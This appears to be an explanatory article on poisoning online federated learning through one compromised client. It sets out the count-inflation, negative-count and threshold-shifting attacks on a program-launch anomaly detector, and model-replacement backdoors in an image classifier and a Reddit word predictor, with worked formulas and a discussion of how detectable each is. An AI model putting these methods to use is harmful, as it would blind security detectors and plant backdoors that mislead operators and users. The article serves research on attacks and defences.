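# Poisoning of online federated learning by a single compromised client in one update round

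## How online federated learning works and what one client controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners keep to themselves. Each owner, or client, trains on its own data and sends only the result to a server. The server merges the results into a shared model and sends it back to all the clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. What people type is ideal for training a program to predict the next word, but few of them would want it copied to a data centre. Google has since trained word prediction and emoji suggestion for Android this way. Apple has done the same for speech recognition in Siri, and other groups have built such systems for hospitals' medical records and for fraud detection at banks (Daly, Xiao and colleagues,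 *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, 2026).

The server in such a system accepts contributions from machines it does not control, made from data it cannot see, and every client then uses the merged model. A fault in one machine's contribution can therefore reach all of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "poisoning" to mean an adversary's interference with a model during its training. The effect of a single poisoned contribution depends first on how the server calculates the merged model.

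### One round

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran a round on Android phones. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network report to the server that they are ready. The server picks a few hundred of them, out of perhaps tens of thousands, and sends each one training instructions and the current global model, which for a neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back the result, called its local model. The server ignores phones that respond too late, merges the local models it has received into a new global model, and starts the next round from there. If too few phones respond in time, it abandons the round. Rounds have grown since then. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report that Google trained a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days,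 with 6,500 phones in each round.

Local training usually means gradient descent. The client runs a small batch of its examples through the model, measures the error, and works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise that error fastest. It then moves the weights a short step the opposite way:

w ← w − η · ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w stands for the weights, b for the batch, ℓ for the error and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The client repeats this step for every batch, often going through all its data several times.

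The most common aggregation rule is the weighted average that McMahan and colleagues proposed under the name federated averaging:

new global model = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

Client k submits the local model wₖ, trained on nₖ of the round's n examples. The server multiplies each local model by nₖ/n and adds the results to get the new global model. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their values for one weight after training are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new global value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server does the same for every other weight. Clients may also send only their changes from the last global model. The server then averages the changes in the same way and adds the average to the last global model, which gives the same result.

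A client's weight in the average is thus nₖ/n, or about 0.015 per cent in a round of 6,500 clients with equal amounts of data. But the client itself reports nₖ. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each client contributes its update and its count of examples, and the server cannot count the examples itself because it has no access to them.

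Some global models are much simpler than neural networks. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, attacked a detector of unusual program launches in which each local model is a table, listing how often one program on that computer started another. The server adds the tables up:

C(a, b) = c₁(a, b) + c₂(a, b) + … + c_K(a, b)

If three computers report that program a started program b 4, 0 and 7 times, the global count is 11. If a fourth falsely reports 500, the count becomes 511. The sum includes the false entry in full, so other clients' reports reduce its relative effect only by making the total larger. One client can therefore distort the count for a rare pair of programs more easily than for a pair that is common everywhere.

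In online federated learning, training never finishes. At regular intervals the clients gather fresh data and submit again, and the server issues a new global model. Operators do this because conditions change and a fixed model goes out of date. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attack detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors because normal sensor readings shift over the months, so an attacker can feed them false readings before the next retraining. The real poisoning cases they document also involve systems that kept learning from data sent by outsiders, though none was federated. These were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal.

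Regular rebuilding also limits how long a fault lasts. If the server makes each table only from the latest counts, a false count drops out at the next rebuild unless the attacker repeats it. A neural network starts each round from the previous global model, so a fault carries over and fades as updates from honest clients overwrite it. Even a fault that lasts a single day may be enough for an intruder who needs a detector to miss one event.

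### Corrupting the data or the submission

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or changing examples, while the training itself runs as intended. Someone might try this by typing the same odd phrase into an unmodified phone for a week. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending the server a false local model, for example by rewriting the numbers that the phone sends.

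Model poisoning is the stronger of the two, as Shome and Eiers (2026) note in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, because the submission need not come from ordinary training. An attacker who can submit anything can also train on bad data and submit the result, so model poisoning can do at least as much. It can do more because training limits how far, and in which directions, the local model can move. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. In one of their experiments, McMahan and colleagues trained on 600 images of handwritten digits in batches of 50 with 20 passes, which makes 240 steps, at a learning rate of 0.1. If no gradient is longer than 1, the local model ends up at most 0.1 × 240 × 1 = 24 units from the global model, whatever the images show. In practice it ends up nearer, since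 the steps partly cancel and the gradients shrink as the model fits its data. False examples can lengthen the gradients somewhat, but they can only push the model in directions that training on some set of examples would produce. An attacker who writes the local model by hand can place it 24,000 units away in any direction, and can therefore enlarge the update to make up for the client's small share of the average.

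The same holds for tables of counts. To poison the data, the attacker has to launch the programs, thousands of times if need be, on a machine where other security tools may be watching. To poison the model, the attacker edits a cell. The cell can even hold a negative number, which no amount of launching would produce. (Kirichenko and colleagues use "model poisoning" and "data poisoning" as two names for one thing. Their adversary edits the table, so in NIST's terms it is model poisoning.)

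Some systems try to prevent clients from falsifying their updates. Google's 2019 system used Android's remote attestation, which checks that a genuine device is running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues credited it with "some protection" against compromised phones, but acknowledged that it does not stop content farms, where owners feed chosen data to unmodified phones. Intel's OpenFL software has clients train inside secure hardware, so that the server can verify which code ran before it accepts an update. In Google's newest system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted training data, and secure hardware on the server side trains the model. A compromised phone in that system can falsify only its data, because it sends no update. This rules out model poisoning by clients, although the system's builders argue for it on grounds of privacy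 and efficiency.

### What the attacker may want

The crudest aim is to reduce accuracy for everyone, such as by making a phone keyboard suggest the wrong next word to all its users. NIST classes this as an attack on availability because users can no longer rely on the service. It is also the easiest to notice, because standard accuracy measures fall. Vassilev and colleagues add that in federated systems it usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients. A server that takes a plain average is more exposed than that suggests, because there is no limit to how far one extreme submission can shift the average.

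Other attackers want the model to make one chosen error. For example, a spam filter might work as well as before except that it lets through a particular message from a particular sender. Its accuracy on ordinary mail stays the same, so testing the new global model on ordinary mail does not reveal the error. Kirichenko and colleagues describe an adversary of this kind, who wants one pair of programs, and no other, to stop raising an alarm.

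A backdoor is a planted fault that makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose, typically all those that carry a certain mark, and behave normally otherwise. For example, an office door with face recognition might admit employees and reject strangers as it should, but open for anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. Researchers have poisoned face-recognition models using sunglasses and earrings as the mark. This flexibility requires the attacker to act twice, once during training and again when presenting the mark. Backdoors also tend to fade. According to the NIST taxonomy, the global model loses most of them if the compromised clients do not take part regularly, which is a disadvantage for an attacker with a single submission.

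NIST's remaining category, attacks on privacy, concerns what an adversary can learn about the data or the model, and involves no planted fault.

### One client, one submission

In the threat model described by Kirichenko and colleagues, the adversary controls a single client, which can submit one local model for merging. The adversary controls everything on that client, including the data, the training software, and the exact values it submits. The adversary also knows the last global model, because the server sent it to every client, and can work out how the system operates by studying the compromised machine.

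The attacker does not control the server, the aggregation rule or any other client, and does not know what the other clients are about to send. To bring a global count to exactly 1,000, the attacker has to estimate how much the honest clients will contribute, using only what they contributed last time. If their last total was 200 and the attacker adds 800, but the honest clients now report 150, the count reaches only 950. The attacker therefore needs a margin for error. NIST calls this a gray-box attack, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system.

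Most research on defences assumes more than one malicious client. Shome and Eiers describe the usual setting as one in which some number of clients, often any number below half, are malicious, may coordinate and know the current global model. In their experiments, 9 of 25 clients are malicious. The literature calls such participants Byzantine clients, meaning clients that may submit anything, whether through malice or malfunction. A lone attacker with one submission can also send anything, but has no accomplices and cannot try again. A defence that withstands nine attackers may still fail against one. The nine in that experiment were trying to ruin the model's accuracy, and a filter tuned to that kind of damage may well miss a single client with a narrower aim.

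The submission also has to be included in a round. This happens automatically in a small system where every client reports every day. On phones, it depends partly on chance. During the 38 days of the Japanese keyboard run, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed at least once.

### Honest submissions that look wrong

An engineer who trains a model in one place can inspect the training examples and remove suspicious ones. One established method discards every example that makes the model less accurate when added. A federated server receives only the clients' submissions, and honest submissions differ too much from each other for the server to reliably identify a poisoned one by comparing them.

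Honest clients' data often differ at the same moment, which is called heterogeneity. One phone reflects one person's habits, and some people use an app far more than others. McMahan and colleagues formalize this by comparing f(w), the error of model w averaged over everybody's data, with Fₖ(w), its error on client k's data. If examples were assigned to clients at random, the data would be IID ("independent and identically distributed"), and Fₖ would equal f on average. Real clients' data are non-IID, so Fₖ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of f. The computers in the launch-detector study also differed for innocent reasons. For example, a software developer's machine may start thousands of short-lived programs just by compiling code.

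Concept drift is non-malicious change over time in the data or in what the data mean. In early 2020, people began typing "corona" far more often, and they meant the virus rather than the beer. When a company installs new office software, its computers start programs they have never started before. Kirichenko and colleagues remark that drift could easily have caused the same change they saw in one of their poisoned models. Drift is hardest to tell from poisoning when it does not reach every client at once, because the first computer to receive the new software will look very much like a lone attacker for a round.

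Local training also makes honest submissions differ, because each client trains only on its own data between rounds. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on different small sets of images and averaged them. The average was better than either model when both had started from the same weights, but it was a bad model when they had started from different random weights. Starting every round from one global model therefore keeps local models close enough to merge. But each model in that experiment trained for 240 steps on 600 images, which is about the point at which it begins to overfit them. Longer local training reduces communication but makes honest submissions differ more.

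*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, lists ordinary faults such as bugs in the software that prepares the data, wrong labels and unreliable clients. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) mentions that phones in the same system run different versions of the software.

Shome and Eiers write an honest submission as μ + ξ, where μ is the average honest submission of the round and ξ is the client's honest deviation from it. A malicious submission is μ + ξ + δ, where δ is the poison. The server receives only the sum, so it has to estimate μ and the normal size of ξ from the other submissions. This is difficult because drift keeps moving μ from round to round and heterogeneity widens the range of ξ. A δ no larger than an ordinary ξ will tend to go undetected. Shome and Eiers argue that so small a δ is also less likely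 to affect the global model much. That argument is reasonable in their setting, where clients hold similar data and the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. It is weaker when the attacker wants to cause a single chosen error, since a small change in the right place may be enough.

In some systems, the server can compare a client's update with that client's earlier ones. Google's 2019 system could not, because phones joined anonymously and the server kept no record of individual updates, so that nobody could steal one. These choices protect users, but they also prevent investigators from examining individual updates later.

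### When the server sees only the sum

Many systems also hide each client's update from the server, because an update can reveal private information. A keyboard model, for example, typically has certain weights that change only if the user typed a certain word, so the operator could learn from the update which words a person uses. The server needs only the total of all updates to compute the average, so these systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the total and nothing else.

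In the basic scheme of Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so it wraps around like the hours on a clock. For example, clients A, B and C might hold the values 5, 7 and 9, with arithmetic modulo 100. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 45, and B and C on 20.

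| Client | Private value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30, +45 | 80 |
| B | 7 | −30, +20 | 97 |
| C | 9 | −45, −20 | 44 |

The three received numbers add up to 221, which wraps to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. Each received number looks random on its own. The full protocol adds further secrets so that the server can still compute the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

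If C is the attacker and submits 60 instead of 9, the server receives 95 from C instead of 44, and it can't interpret either number on its own. The sum comes to 72, but the server can't tell whether one client sent something strange or all three had an unusual day. The protocol wasn't designed to detect this. Its security analysis assumes that every client follows the rules and considers only what a prying server could learn.

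Google has used secure aggregation to train keyboard models, with a version that handles thousands of clients per round and models with millions of weights. In its basic form, secure aggregation also rules out most of the defenses an operator would try. For example, a median would ignore one extreme value, but the server can't compute a median because it has only the sum of the clients' values. *CQSA* (2026) and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) both identify the server's inability to see individual updates as an obstacle to catching malicious clients.

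Researchers are looking for ways to restore some of the server's ability to detect malicious updates when it can't inspect them individually. PEAR computes how similar encrypted updates are to one another and weights them accordingly. FedGT borrows from group testing, which pools blood samples and retests only the pools that come back positive. A client can also prove cryptographically that it carried out its part of a computation faithfully, without revealing its data. Such a proof would rule out updates that didn't come from training, but it wouldn't show that the training data were accurate.

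## A single falsified table in a detector of unusual program launches

The launch detector that Kirichenko and colleagues attacked in 2020 has no secure aggregation, so its server receives every client's table in readable form and could inspect each one before adding them up. A false table can therefore escape notice only if the honest tables vary enough that it doesn't stand out.

The three researchers worked with F-Secure, a Finnish security company, on SHERPA, an EU-funded project that studies how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights. They wanted a practical demonstration because, in their experience, companies seldom fix a weakness until it harms someone or someone shows a working attack. Kirichenko and Marchal (2020) had presented the study at greater length that September, shortly before the article, in *D3.5 Technical Options and Interventions (Interim report)*.

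The imagined intruder has broken into one computer and found a flaw in a program that often starts other programs. The intruder wants to use the flaw to make this program start another common program that it hardly ever starts. That launch would raise an alarm on any protected machine. So the intruder first edits the table on the compromised computer, waits for the server to merge it, and makes the launch only after the new global model has reached every client.

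### How the detector scores a launch

Programs often start other programs, as when a browser opens a PDF reader. The first program is called the parent and the second the child. The researchers found from records of past break-ins that an especially reliable warning sign is a common parent starting a common child that it rarely starts. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word almost never starts the command prompt. When it does, the likely cause is a malicious document from a targeted email. A pair that contains a rare program is a much weaker sign, because installers and updaters are rare and nearly always harmless.

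The detector therefore needs a score that is low only when both programs are common and the pair is not. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, SHERPA's follow-up on defences, give the formula:

score(a, b) = [(C(a, b) + α₁) / (T + β₁)] ÷ [(P(a) + α₂) / (T + β₂) × (Q(b) + α₃) / (T + β₃)]

C(a, b) is again the global count of program a starting program b. P(a) is the number of times a started anything, Q(b) the number of times anything started b, and T the total number of launches. The α and β terms are constants that smooth the result and guard against awkward cases such as a division by zero. Without them the formula shrinks to

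score(a, b) = C(a, b) × T / (P(a) × Q(b))

If parents and children were paired at random, a would start b about P(a) × Q(b) / T times. The score is the actual count divided by this expected count. A score of 1 means the pair occurs as often as expected by chance, and a score near zero means it occurs far less often. Linguists use the logarithm of the same ratio, called pointwise mutual information, to find words that occur together more often than chance, such as "Hong" and "Kong". The detector doesn't take the logarithm, so honest counts never give a negative score.

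Suppose a small network reports 1,000,000 launches in a day. Program a started 10,000 of them, 5,000 were launches of b, and a started b once. If launches were random, we would expect a to start b 10,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 times. The score is the actual count divided by the expected count, or 1/50 = 0.02, which the detector treats as suspicious. If an installer started only three programs that day, one of which was b, the expected count would be 3 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.015. Its score would be about 67, so the detector would not treat that launch as suspicious.

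To decide how low is too low, the server lines up all the day's launches by score and cuts the line at fixed shares of the total. The top 90 per cent go into anomaly category 1, which means ordinary. The next 9 per cent go into category 10, the next 0.9 per cent into category 20, and so on, with each band a tenth the size of the one before. (Marchal and colleagues later renumbered the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on.) A launch belongs to a category if enough other launches score lower:

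| Category | Share of launches that must score lower | Number of launches on the day of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2,247,884 |
| 10 | 1% | 224,788 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 22,479 |
| 30 | 0.01% | 2,248 |
| 40 | 0.001% | 225 |
| 50 | 0.0001% | 22 |

Launches with even lower scores fall into categories 60 and 90, the most suspicious. Because the cutoffs are set as shares rather than fixed scores, the server recalculates the thresholds in every round. An attacker can therefore target both the score of one pair and the thresholds it has to clear.

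### One day of launches from 247 clients

The researchers used tables from a real network of 247 clients, each covering 24 hours. Together the tables held 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 different pairs. The average client reported 91,007 launches, but one client reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total. The other 246 averaged about 68,600. The researchers say that such differences, which a single compilation job can cause, do not harm the detector.

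A client typically records only a small part of the 41,975 pairs. One that the researchers picked at random recorded 556 pairs and 93,423 launches on its last normal day.

The researchers simulated the attacks on these data. In each simulation, they edited one client's table, merged it with the other clients' next submissions, and checked which category the target pair ended up in.

### Raising the count of one pair

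The simplest attack is to report launches of the target pair that never happened. In the small network above, let one client add 500 launches of b by a. The pair count rises from 1 to 501. The parent and child counts rise too, to 10,500 and 5,500, and the total to 1,000,500. The new score is

501 × 1,000,500 / (10,500 × 5,500) ≈ 8.7

The pair has gone from a fiftieth of the chance rate to almost nine times that rate, although the false launches make up only 0.05 per cent of the total. The attack works because a few hundred launches can multiply the very small number in the numerator many times over but hardly change the large numbers around it.

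An attacker does better to calculate how many false launches to add than to enter the largest number that fits, because too many lower the score. Each false launch also counts towards the totals for the parent and the child, so the expected number of launches rises along with the actual number. In this example the score peaks at about 35 after about 7,000 false launches. With a million it would fall back to about 2, because a and b would then count as extremely common programs.

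Kirichenko and colleagues did this calculation for ten rare pairs chosen at random. They used the last global model to work out the count that would just move each pair into a chosen category, then wrote that count into the client's table. About half of these attempts succeeded, and all of them did when the count was raised by 20 per cent. A success rate of one half is about what one would expect when an attacker aims exactly at a threshold, because the honest clients' new reports will push the pair slightly over it or leave it slightly short. However, ten pairs on one network are a small sample, and a network whose activity changes faster from day to day would need a wider margin.

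The number of false launches needed varied greatly between targets. One target was fshoster32.exe, a component of F-Secure's own software, starting the Chrome browser. In the version of the article on F-Secure's blog, Kirichenko and colleagues report that 410 launches brought this pair into category 20 and 3,244 brought it into category 1. For the database program postgres.exe starting conhost.exe, which runs Windows command-line windows, reaching the same categories took 13,683 and 145,920 launches.

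The formula explains the gap. The number of launches needed to reach a given score grows with the product of the parent's and the child's counts. Suppose a network has 22.5 million launches a day and the attacker will accept a score of 1. If the parent and the child each have a count of 50,000, about 112 false launches are enough. If each has a count 20 times as high, 1,000,000, the attacker needs about 49,000 false launches, more than 400 times as many. Likewise, the researchers found that a few hundred or a few thousand launches were enough whenever one of the two programs had a count only in the tens of thousands.

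They suggested limiting the damage by having clients submit frequencies instead of counts. Each table would then add up to 1, giving every client 1/247 of the total influence. This would reduce the influence of the client with a quarter of all launches, but it would do very little against the attack on Chrome. If an average client adds 410 launches to its 91,007, they make up 0.45 per cent of its table. Divided by 247, that is about 0.0018 per cent of the global model, the same share as when the server added raw counts. Marchal and colleagues later tested normalisation and found that it did not stop the attacks.

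### Negative counts

The second attack makes the two programs look rare, so that one launching the other no longer seems odd. The score rises when P(a) or Q(b) falls. An attacker cannot stop honest clients from reporting their launches, but it can cancel those reports by entering a negative number, which a plain sum allows.

In the small network, the attacker could enter −9,900 among the parent's other launches and −4,950 among the child's. This would reduce the parent's global count from 10,000 to 100 and the child's from 5,000 to 50, and raise the pair's score from 0.02 to about 197 without changing the pair's own count.

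In the study this attack succeeded in 70 per cent of cases when the goal was category 1 and in 80 per cent when it was category 20. In some failures the score did not rise enough. In others the attacker subtracted too much and the score turned negative, which put the pair in category 90, the worst result for the attacker. Such errors are hard to avoid because the attacker has to reduce a large count to a small remainder without knowing the count's next value. Suppose the attacker expects the honest clients to report 10,000 launches by the parent and subtracts 9,900 to leave 100. If they report 9,800, only 2 per cent fewer than expected, the global count is −100. The researchers tried adjusting their figures for the uncertainty, as they had in the first attack, but it made no difference.

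A server can stop this attack by discarding any table with a negative entry, such as −9,900, because a program can't be launched a negative number of times. The server must see each table separately to do this, because a total of 100 doesn't show whether any of the entries added to get it were negative.

### Moving the thresholds

The third attack leaves the target pair unchanged and alters the other launches. A launch's category depends on how many other launches score lower, so the attacker can make the target seem less suspicious by adding enough launches with even lower scores.

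Suppose that 50 launches in the small network, or 0.005 per cent of the total, score below the target's 0.02. This puts the target in category 40. One client then adds 500 launches of other pairs, all with scores below 0.02. The number of lower-scoring launches rises to 550, or 0.055 per cent, and the target moves to category 30, although its own score has hardly changed.

The added launches must still score low after the server counts them, which limits how many the attacker can add for each pair of programs. The limit is highest for pairs of very common programs. If a parent started programs 200,000 times in the small network and a child was started 100,000 times, the parent would be expected to start the child 20,000 times by chance. The attacker could report nearly 400 of these launches before the pair's score reached 0.02.

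To find such pairs, Kirichenko and colleagues matched the 100 programs that most often launched others with the 100 that were most often launched, giving 10,000 pairs. They calculated how many launches they could add to each usable pair without it overtaking the target, and cut every figure by 10 per cent in case the honest counts changed.

The researchers tried this on two targets, each of which had occurred only once in the network that day. The first was again F-Secure's component starting Chrome, in category 50. It had 616 usable pairs, which took an average of 15 launches each. These 9,047 false launches moved the target to category 30. The second was OfficeClickToRun.exe, which updates Microsoft Office, starting rundll32.exe, which runs code from Windows library files. This target was in category 40, so its score started higher and left more room beneath it. It had 3,258 usable pairs,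 which took an average of 106 launches each. These 345,466 false launches moved the target to category 10.

Both results follow almost directly from how the categories work. A launch enters category 30 when about 2,248 others score lower, and category 20 when about 22,479 do, so 9,047 launches should get the target into category 30 but no further. Similarly, 345,466 launches are more than the 224,788 needed for category 10 but well short of the 2.2 million needed for category 1, which is as many as 25 average clients report in a day.

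This method requires many more false launches than simply raising the count. The same Chrome pair needed only 410 to reach category 20 by the direct method, and 9,047 to reach the more suspicious category 30 by this one. The attacker also cannot choose the final category freely, since it depends on how many usable pairs there are. But the target pair never appears among the false entries, so an investigator who later searches the submitted tables for the pair that the intruder used will find nothing unusual.

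Lowering the thresholds also has wider side effects than raising one count, which mainly keeps the detector from flagging one pair, because the thresholds apply to every launch on every client. Any pair that scores above the target may move into a less suspicious category along with it, which could help intruders who had nothing to do with the poisoning. In both experiments, the thresholds had been well spread out before the attack but ended up close together just below the target's score.

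Patel (2021) argues in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, F-Secure's article on the follow-up work, that the three techniques apply to essentially any model that sets thresholds on a statistical distribution and keeps training on data from many clients. Kirichenko and colleagues name card-fraud prevention, spam filters and recommendation systems among the possible targets, but they tested only the launch detector. The same arithmetic should apply wherever a server adds up uncapped counts and ranks the results, though the difficulty of an attack would depend on how sparse each system's counts are.

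### How well the false launches hide

The researchers call the smaller attacks stealthy, mainly because the numbers are small. They describe 9,047 launches as a drop in the bucket next to the 90,000 or so that an average client reports. That description is generous, because 9,047 launches are a tenth of an average client's table, although they are only 0.04 per cent of the global total. The server receives the table before it calculates the total.

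| Target pair and attack | Result | False launches | Share of global total | Compared with an average client's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure component → Chrome, count raised | category 20 | 410 | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| F-Secure component → Chrome, count raised | category 1 | 3,244 | 0.01% | 4% |
| postgres → conhost, count raised | category 20 | 13,683 | 0.06% | 15% |
| postgres → conhost, count raised | category 1 | 145,920 | 0.65% | 160% |
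| F-Secure component → Chrome, thresholds moved | category 50 to 30 | 9,047 | 0.04% | 10% |
| Office updater → rundll32, thresholds moved | category 40 to 10 | 345,466 | 1.5% | 380% |

An extra tenth would not stand out by volume alone in a network where one client reports 60 times the average. The researchers note that even the largest attack could go unnoticed on that client, because its 345,466 launches would be only 6 per cent of what the client already reports. But an intruder who has compromised only one client has to use whichever one that is, and the other 246 machines were far less busy.

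The kind of launch a client reports reveals the attack more clearly than the number of launches. In the attack that moved the Chrome pair from category 50 to category 30, every false launch had to score below the target. A launch is in category 50 only if fewer than about 225 others score lower, so the 247 clients had honestly reported fewer than about 225 launches in that range in total. The attacker's client added 9,047, at least 40 times as many. In the attack on the Office updater, the false launches outnumbered the honest ones in their range by more than 150 to 1.

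By this measure, even the smallest attack is conspicuous. The Chrome pair was in category 50 before the attack, and its 410 false launches outnumber all the launches that the whole network had reported in category 50 and the more suspicious categories. A server that scored each incoming table with the previous global model, before the false counts could improve the pair's score, would find all 410 in one client's row for that pair. Marchal and colleagues later built a detector based on this trait, and it caught every poisoned table in their tests with a single attacker.

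Moving the thresholds also makes the table noticeably longer. The client that the researchers picked at random listed 556 pairs on a normal day. An attacker on that machine would have to add launches to 616 pairs of common programs that rarely appear together, which might well double the number of rows. The larger attack, with 3,258 pairs, could make the table nearly seven times as long.

The researchers compared individual tables by their whole distributions of scores. They plotted four clients' honest tables and found them "all completely different", which rules out any filter that rejects a table for being unlike the others or the global model. Comparing a client's table with its own earlier ones worked better. When they added the 13,683 or 145,920 false launches of the database pair to their example client's normal table, the difference at low scores was clear. They judged that the attack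 on the Chrome pair, with false launches in the hundreds, was still difficult to detect this way. The comparison also requires honest earlier tables, so it would be less useful against a client that the intruder had controlled since it joined.

The evidence for stealth is therefore mixed. The researchers conclude that their attacks in general were hard to detect because of their modest scale. That is fair for the attacks with a few hundred or a few thousand launches, if the server checks only volumes or the general shape of the scores, but not for a false table almost five times the average size.

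### Whether drift could explain the change

The researchers had a second reason to think the smaller threshold attack would escape notice. They plotted the scores of all launches in the global model before and after adding the 9,047 false ones. The two curves looked identical at full scale, but enlarging the part near zero showed that the density there had roughly doubled, from 0.002 to 0.004. They argued that concept drift could easily cause a change of that size.

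The argument is somewhat persuasive because legitimate changes move the thresholds in every round anyway. Marchal and colleagues attribute these shifts to new software, program and firmware updates, and changes in people's habits and device use. Any of these can make established programs launch each other in combinations that were rare the day before. An operator who sees slightly lower thresholds in the morning cannot know what they would have been without the attack.

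The larger threshold attack, however, raised the density near zero by a factor of 30, which the researchers said "should raise eyebrows (and perhaps an automated alarm)". A server that tracked its own thresholds from one round to the next would catch it.

The article does not report how much the density near zero varies between two ordinary days, so it is hard to say how safe a doubling would be. In the first attack, honest reports changed enough from one round to the next to spoil about half of the exactly calculated attempts, but never enough to defeat a margin of 20 per cent. The changes that mattered there were probably fairly small, much smaller than a doubling. But those attempts depended partly on the counts of common programs, which are steadier than the few launches at the very bottom of the scale. A few hundred unusual launches after a software update might double the density there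 even without an attack.

Drift could hide the attack more easily in the global model than in the tables it is built from. An update that reaches many computers adds a few odd launches to many tables, whereas the attacker's 9,047 all come from one. New software is also a less plausible explanation than it may seem, because a new program is rare at first, and the formula gives high scores to pairs that contain a rare program. An innocent change would have to make hundreds of pairs of well-established programs start each other on a single machine. That is possible, for instance on a computer where someone is testing software, but it would be unusual.

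The attack on a single pair is much harder to tell from an honest change, because it adds launches to only one row and a program may start another repeatedly for ordinary reasons. For example, an administrator might set up a new script on a database server that makes postgres.exe start conhost.exe 13,683 times in a day. The row in that client's table would be identical to the attacker's, and someone would have to examine the machine to tell which it was.

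## One enlarged update in an image classifier and a word predictor

The intruder who attacked the launch detector knew which cell of the table to change, but a neural network's answers depend on millions of weights at once. An attacker who wants one chosen error therefore has to train a copy of the network until it makes that error, and then get the copy's weights into the global model. The server also averages the local models instead of adding them up, which dilutes whatever one client sends. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018; final conference version 2020) introduced the one-round backdoor in federated neural networks, showing that a single client could overcome the dilution in a single round. The method, called model replacement, works against a server that averages whatever it receives.

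### Why averaging removes an ordinary poisoned update

Suppose ten phones take part in a round, and one has trained on mislabelled pictures so that its local model classifies striped cars as birds. One weight is 2.0 in the global model, and the backdoor requires it to be 2.3. The poisoned phone submits 2.3, the other nine submit values close to 2.0, and the average is about 2.03. The weight has moved a tenth of the way to 2.3, which is probably too little to change how the model classifies any car. In the next round, ten honest phones start from 2.03, and training on their own pictures of cars may well move the weight back toward 2.0.

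Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this kind of data poisoning as their baseline. They found that a single submission in one round did not introduce the backdoor at all. The attacker had to be selected often, and even then the model learned the backdoor very slowly.

### Model replacement

The attacker can make up for the dilution by multiplying. The backdoor needs a change of 0.3, and the server will divide that change by ten, so the phone enlarges it tenfold and submits 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0. If the other nine stay near 2.0, the new global value is

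(5.0 + 9 × 2.0) / 10 = 2.3

The same multiplication works for every other weight, so after one round the global model is, approximately, the attacker's copy.

For the general case, Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the aggregation rule as

new global model = G + (η/n) · [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (L_m − G)]

G is the last global model, and L₁ to L_m are the local models of the m clients in the round. Unlike in earlier formulas, n is the number of clients in the whole system, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in each round. If η equals n/m, the rule is a plain average of the local models.

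The attacker, client m, wants the new global model to be X. Solving the equation for L_m gives

L_m = G + (n/η) · (X − G) − [(L₁ − G) + … + (L_{m−1} − G)]

The attacker does not know the last bracket, which holds the honest updates of the same round. Near convergence, though, when more training hardly improves the model, the bracket is small. The global model has already learned what the clients have in common, and each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. These updates point in different directions and roughly cancel. Without the bracket, the formula becomes

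L_m ≈ G + (n/η) · (X − G)

An update multiplied by n/η therefore survives the average at full strength. In the example n/η is 10.

The attack works even if the honest updates do not cancel exactly. If the other nine phones average 2.02 instead of 2.0, the new value is 2.318, so the global model is the attacker's copy plus a small change from ordinary training. The factor can also be inexact. With a factor of 5, the phone would submit 3.5 and the weight would move to 2.15, halfway to the attacker's value. In the word predictor, where full replacement required a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors also gave high backdoor accuracy and that larger ones did not ruin the model. This tolerance helps an attacker who has only one submission and may not know n or η.

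The multiplication makes the update many times longer than the change the attacker wants, which makes the attack easy to spot. Norm clipping, a common defense, shrinks any update longer than a set length before the server merges it.

### Striped cars and restaurant sentences

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients and trained a network with 2.7 million weights. The attacker wanted the global model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a wall with vertical stripes.

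The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Each of the 83,293 clients was a single user, with 247 posts on average. The network had 10 million weights. The attacker wanted it to predict a chosen word after a chosen phrase, for example "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

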